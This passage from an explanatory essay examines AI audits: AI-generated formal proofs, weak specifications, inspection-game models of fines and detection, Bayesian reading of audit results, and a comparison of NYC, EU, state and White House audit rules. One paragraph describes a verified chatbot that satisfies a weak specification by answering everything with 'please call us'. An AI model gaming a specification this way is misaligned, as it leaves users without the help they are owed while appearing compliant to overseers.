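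Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that these techniques couldn't yet provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems, although further research might make them practically useful. Dalrymple contributed to the document, so this wasn't only the view of sceptics. The judgement still seems to hold for language models themselves, since the 2026 certificates for GPT-2 don't cover replacing even a single word.

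### What cheap proofs change

Writing formal proofs used to take experts years, but AI has made it much faster. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. A month later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's developers and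 users certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Proofs this long are useful because Lean checks the steps, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement at the top matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is short and uses definitions that mathematicians agreed on long ago.

The bank could benefit in the same way where its claims are equally clear. After every update to the refund program, it could have AI write a new proof, and an auditor's computer could check that proof in minutes. This would make it more practical to install only updates that come with a proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the AI would be proving facts about particular programs. AI could also rewrite a program to make it easier to verify. Formalising an argument can also expose mistakes, as it did in the published work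 on finite simple groups, though most of those mistakes were minor.

A formal claim that the chatbot causes no serious harm would have to include a model of its customers, which might run to thousands of lines, and someone would have to check those lines against what customers do. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumption that 2% of wrong advice leads to serious harm, but checking the 2% figure requires data about customers.

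Weak specifications also become more dangerous when proofs are easier to produce. Suppose the specification requires that a chatbot never give wrong information about fees. A chatbot that answers every question with "please call us" satisfies it. A provider that uses AI to search for the cheapest system with a valid proof may well end up with a chatbot like this. To prevent that, the specification would also have to require useful answers, for example to at least 90% of questions about fees, and someone would have to define "useful".

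AI can also help draft specifications, but a draft may be valid code and still mean the wrong thing. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would still have to check the meaning of each translation, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim.

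### Who writes the specification

A provider that writes the specification for its own system knows that system best, but it has a reason to choose a claim that is easy to prove. A bank might advertise a "mathematically verified" loan model when it has proved only that every score lies between 0 and 1. An auditor who writes the specification is more independent but has no authority to decide how much risk customers should bear. Legislators have that authority but rarely state their requirements as formulas.

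Experts can't settle the matter alone, because people disagree about how AI systems should behave. Song and colleagues call this disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and look for acceptable ways to manage it, such as voting. For the bank, a regulator could set the acceptable level of harm after consulting customers, and engineers could translate that decision into a formula. The people who made the decision would need a way to check the translation without reading the formula.

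One way to check the formula is to test it on real cases. Before anyone starts on a proof, a panel that includes customers could judge 200 randomly chosen complaints about the chatbot, without seeing how the formula classifies them. If the formula's classification differs from the panel's on 12 of the 200, the formula misclassifies roughly 6% of complaints. A proof that the chatbot satisfies the formula would not reduce that error rate.

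## From an audit finding to accountability

An audit can test the right property and still change nothing if no one has to act on its findings. In 2018, after pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its civil rights record. The final report, published in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* concludes that the auditors were independent enough, but that nothing forced the company to change.

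The bank's regulator could avoid this by setting rules before the audit starts. The rules should say who must act on a finding. For example, the bank might have 90 days to correct an excessive approval gap, after which the regulator checks again. The rules should also say how much evidence each response requires, because a result that justifies asking for more data may be too weak to justify a fine. They should specify what happens if the bank fails, such as a fine or an order to stop using the model. Finally, they should let people contest the result. The bank should be able to see the auditor's data and ask for a repeat on a fresh sample, and an applicant should be able to show that the audit missed a problem.

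### When breaking the rule pays

Game theorists study deterrence with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to obey a rule and another decides whether to check. Suppose the bank would gain $10 million by breaking the rule, an audit would catch it with probability p, and the penalty is F. Breaking the rule is unprofitable if

p × F > $10 million

In the earlier example with hidden check queries, the chance of detection was 9.5% if the bank changed few answers and 88% if it changed many. The penalty would have to exceed about $105 million in the first case but only about $11.4 million in the second.

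The fine can be smaller if the bank also has to give back what it gained. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses such a condition. If we ignore the cost of preparing reports, the fine must be at least (1 − p) / p times the gain, where p is the chance of detection. That is about $95 million when p is 9.5% and $1.4 million when p is 88%. Forfeiting the gain therefore helps most when detection is already likely.

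Repeated audits catch more violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The fine for each year's violation still matters just as much, because a bank that can gain another $10 million every year faces the same calculation each time.

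The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Reputation. Customers who leave add to the penalty, but only if they hear about the finding and can get a loan elsewhere.
- Differences between companies. A regulator that audits every bank equally often deters the ones with the most to lose. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proves a similar result for companies that audit people who game their classifiers: deterring everyone is optimal only if audits cost nothing.
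- The cost of punishment. Large fines can lead to long court cases or bankrupt a small bank. *Audit Games* (2013) therefore treats punishment as something the inspector has to pay for.
- Accidents. A model may discriminate without anyone at the bank having chosen this, so a fine can only encourage the bank to check more carefully.

False accusations raise the fine needed to deter cheating. Suppose the audit also wrongly flags 5% of compliant banks. A bank that obeys the rule then risks a fine too, so the deterrent is the fine multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. With a 9.5% chance of detection, the fine must exceed $10 million / (0.095 − 0.05), or about $222 million. A compliant bank would then pay about $11 million on average, which is more than the $10 million a dishonest bank gains by cheating. With an 88% chance of detection, a fine of about $12 million is enough.

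An appeal could be a second, independent test on fresh data, with a fine only if the bank fails both. This would reduce the rate of false accusations from 5% to 0.25%. The better audit would still catch 77% of violators, but the weaker one would catch fewer than 1%. A regulator can therefore offer this appeal and still catch most violators only if its original test is good. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for several settings but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

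### Why a larger fine may not improve compliance

So far the auditor has always carried out the audit. If the auditor can choose whether to audit, a larger fine may not change how often the bank breaks the rule. Let c be the cost of an audit, d the probability that an audit catches a violation, and R the value to the auditor of catching one, for example in pay or professional standing. As before, F is the fine and G is the bank's gain. Let a be the probability that the auditor audits and v the probability that the bank breaks the rule.

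The auditor expects to gain v × d × R − c from an audit and nothing from staying at home. If the first amount were positive, the auditor would always audit, and a large enough fine would make the bank obey. But then audits would be a waste of money, the auditor would stop, and the bank would start cheating again. The situation is stable only when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, which requires

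v = c / (d × R) and a = G / (d × F)

The fine appears only in the formula for how often the auditor audits. The figures below assume that the bank gains $10 million and a catch is worth $1 million to the auditor.

| Fine | Cost of an audit | Chance that an audit catches a violation | How often the auditor audits | How often the bank breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $200,000 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
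| $50 million | $200,000 | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| $25 million | $100,000 | 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
| $25 million | $200,000 | 100% | 40% | 20% |

Doubling the fine halves the number of audits but leaves violations unchanged, while halving the cost of an audit halves violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same effect, known as the paradox of penalties, for a game between a solver and an auditor. The result holds only if the expected fine in an audit exceeds the bank's gain from cheating and being certain to catch a violation would be worth more to the auditor than the audit costs; otherwise, the bank always cheats.

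A law that requires an annual audit removes the auditor's choice of whether to audit, so the size of the fine matters again. But the auditor can still decide how thorough to be, so the cheaper tests and provider-supplied proofs described earlier could improve compliance even without higher fines.

### Who pays the auditor

If the bank chooses and pays the auditor, R may be negative, because reporting a violation could lose the auditor next year's contract. Casper and colleagues warn that companies may "opinion-shop" for lenient auditors, which can start a race to the bottom. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) makes a similar point about New York City's hiring law, under which an auditing firm that sets itself stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing business to firms that don't.

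Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by the regulator and a levy on the industry. An insurer that has to cover the damage has a strong reason to want an accurate audit, but it would care mainly about harms that lead to claims. There is little evidence yet on how well these funding arrangements work.

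### How much a pass should change a regulator's mind

Suppose a regulator believes, from past inspections, that 20% of banks break the rule. One bank then passes an audit. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this bank is a violator:

P(violator | pass) = v(1 − p) / [v(1 − p) + (1 − v)(1 − α)]

Here v is the 20% share of violators the regulator started with, p is the chance that the audit fails a violator, and α is the chance that it fails a compliant bank, again 5%. Among 1,000 banks, 200 are violators. An audit that catches 9.5% of the violators passes the other 181, along with 760 compliant banks. Violators therefore make up 181 of the 941 banks that pass, or 19%.

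| Chance that the audit catches a violator | Probability of a violation before the audit | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 20% | 19% | 32% |
| 88% | 20% | 3% | 81% |

A pass in the weaker audit provides almost no evidence of compliance. A fail is more informative, but the bank is still more likely to be compliant than not, so the regulator should order a better test before fining it. These probabilities also depend on how common violations are assumed to be before the audit. If half of all banks broke the rule, a bank that passed the stronger audit would still have an 11% chance of being in violation.

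Opinion-shopping makes a pass less informative even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the bank can hire three auditors, each with an 88% chance of catching a violator, and publish only the best result. If the auditors' errors are independent, a violator gets at least one pass 32% of the time. A published pass then lowers the regulator's probability that the bank is a violator from 20% to about 7%, instead of the 3% that would follow from a single audit. With ten auditors, the probability falls only to about 15%. Requiring the bank to register every audit before it begins would solve this problem.

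### What current rules require

The main audit laws and agreements differ most in what happens after a bad result.

| Rule | Who audits | Claim checked | Access | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent auditor | No pass mark; the auditor compares selection rates by race and sex | Left to the auditor | No duty to correct a disparity; fines for using a tool without an audit |
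| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider; an outside body for some products and biometric systems | The Act's requirements, including appropriate accuracy | Outside bodies see documents and data, and the model itself only as a last resort | Correction or withdrawal; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | No outside auditor required | The developer publishes and follows a safety framework | No auditor's right of access | Up to $1 million per violation |
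| New York, RAISE Act | No outside auditor required | The developer publishes and follows a safety framework | No auditor's right of access | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Outside auditor, every year from 2028 | Substantial compliance with the Act's framework and reporting rules | All materials reasonably necessary | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord | Outside auditor hired by the company | Safety controls work | No reported terms | No legal penalty |

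New York City's law requires auditors to calculate the ratio from the four-fifths rule for each group, which is mathematically easy. But it sets no minimum for this ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that a disparity creates no legal obligation under the law. Cen and Alur add that the rules don't make clear whether the audit covers only the hiring tool or the whole decision process.

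For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half of group A and half of group B score above the median, but the top 10% of applicants all belong to group A. The audit finds no disparity, yet an employer who interviews only the top 10% won't interview anyone from group B.

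Few employers publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. An outsider usually can't tell whether an employer uses no tool covered by the law or is hiding its use of one.

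DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors found 17 potential breaches in a review of 32 companies, while the city had found one. If all 17 were real, the city's chance of detecting a breach was about 6%. The top fine is $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 for a year without an audit. At that detection rate, the expected cost of ignoring the law would be roughly $30,000 a year, which may well be less than the cost of complying.

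The laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, set requirements that are much harder to test. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The auditor then checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules, including whether it has followed its own framework.

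The developer therefore writes much of the specification, so an auditor may find full compliance with a framework that requires very little. Mathematics can support particular claims in the framework. For example, a developer could use a cryptographic commitment to show that it released the same model it tested, or random sampling to estimate how often a filter misses a specified kind of dangerous request. Neither method would prove that the overall risk of catastrophe is low.

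The Act gives auditors fairly strong access, although the developer can make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, but it can hire a different auditor the following year. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The report must describe the audit's methods, but it doesn't have to include the probability that the audit would miss a serious breach, which a regulator would need to apply Bayes' rule.

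The fines are also small. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter a developer that stood to gain $10 million, even if it were certain to be caught, though the state could fine it separately for several violations. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws both rule out private lawsuits under their provisions, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. A person harmed by a developer's model in Illinois would have to rely on other laws.

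The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. For a gain of €10 million and a 9.5% chance of detection, a fine of 3% of turnover is enough to deter companies with turnover above about €3.5 billion. However, the Act classes models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and lets their providers check compliance themselves. The bank's model would therefore normally reach customers without an outside audit, unless a public authority decided to investigate.

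The White House accord has no legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

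*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. The companies have until January 31 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, so the auditors may start before there is a standard to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. The arrangement does at least require the board to act on findings, which Facebook's civil rights audit did not.

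None of the three state laws on frontier models specifies how much data or computing power an auditor should get, although *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* found that both can matter as much as access. Some states have begun to regulate auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California has created a register of AI auditors and barred unregistered auditors from offering audits. Virginia is studying a licence for auditors. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require independent audits nationwide. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of it.

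### False assurance and imperfect evidence

Critics worry that weak audits do more harm than no audits. The German Marshall Fund cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted to US regulators. It suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of the company's services during the same period, including in cases that suggested violations of wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, not an outside standard, and part of the Illinois audit will do the same.

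The harm depends on how people use the result. In the example with 1,000 banks, the weaker audit passed 181 of the 200 violators. If the regulator stopped checking every bank that passed, these 181 would be less likely to be caught than if there had been no audit. A law that protected companies from lawsuits once they had passed would likewise leave the violators' customers worse off than if there had been no audit.

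The case for imperfect audits is that regulators know too little to write better rules, and audits are one way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's law on similar grounds. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that the government can check and use in future policy. Even New York City's law has let outsiders see how auditors interpret its rules. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 published bias audits from the law's first 16 months. The restricted investigation at OpenAI also produced useful evidence, although the investigators couldn't judge the company's safeguards.

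The case for evidence seems stronger as long as a pass gives the provider no protection and the report states what the audit could have missed. Even the weaker bank audit would then be of some use, because 19 of the 59 banks it fails are violators, a higher share than among all 1,000 banks. A regulator who can do only 59 thorough inspections would find more violators by inspecting these banks than by choosing banks at random.
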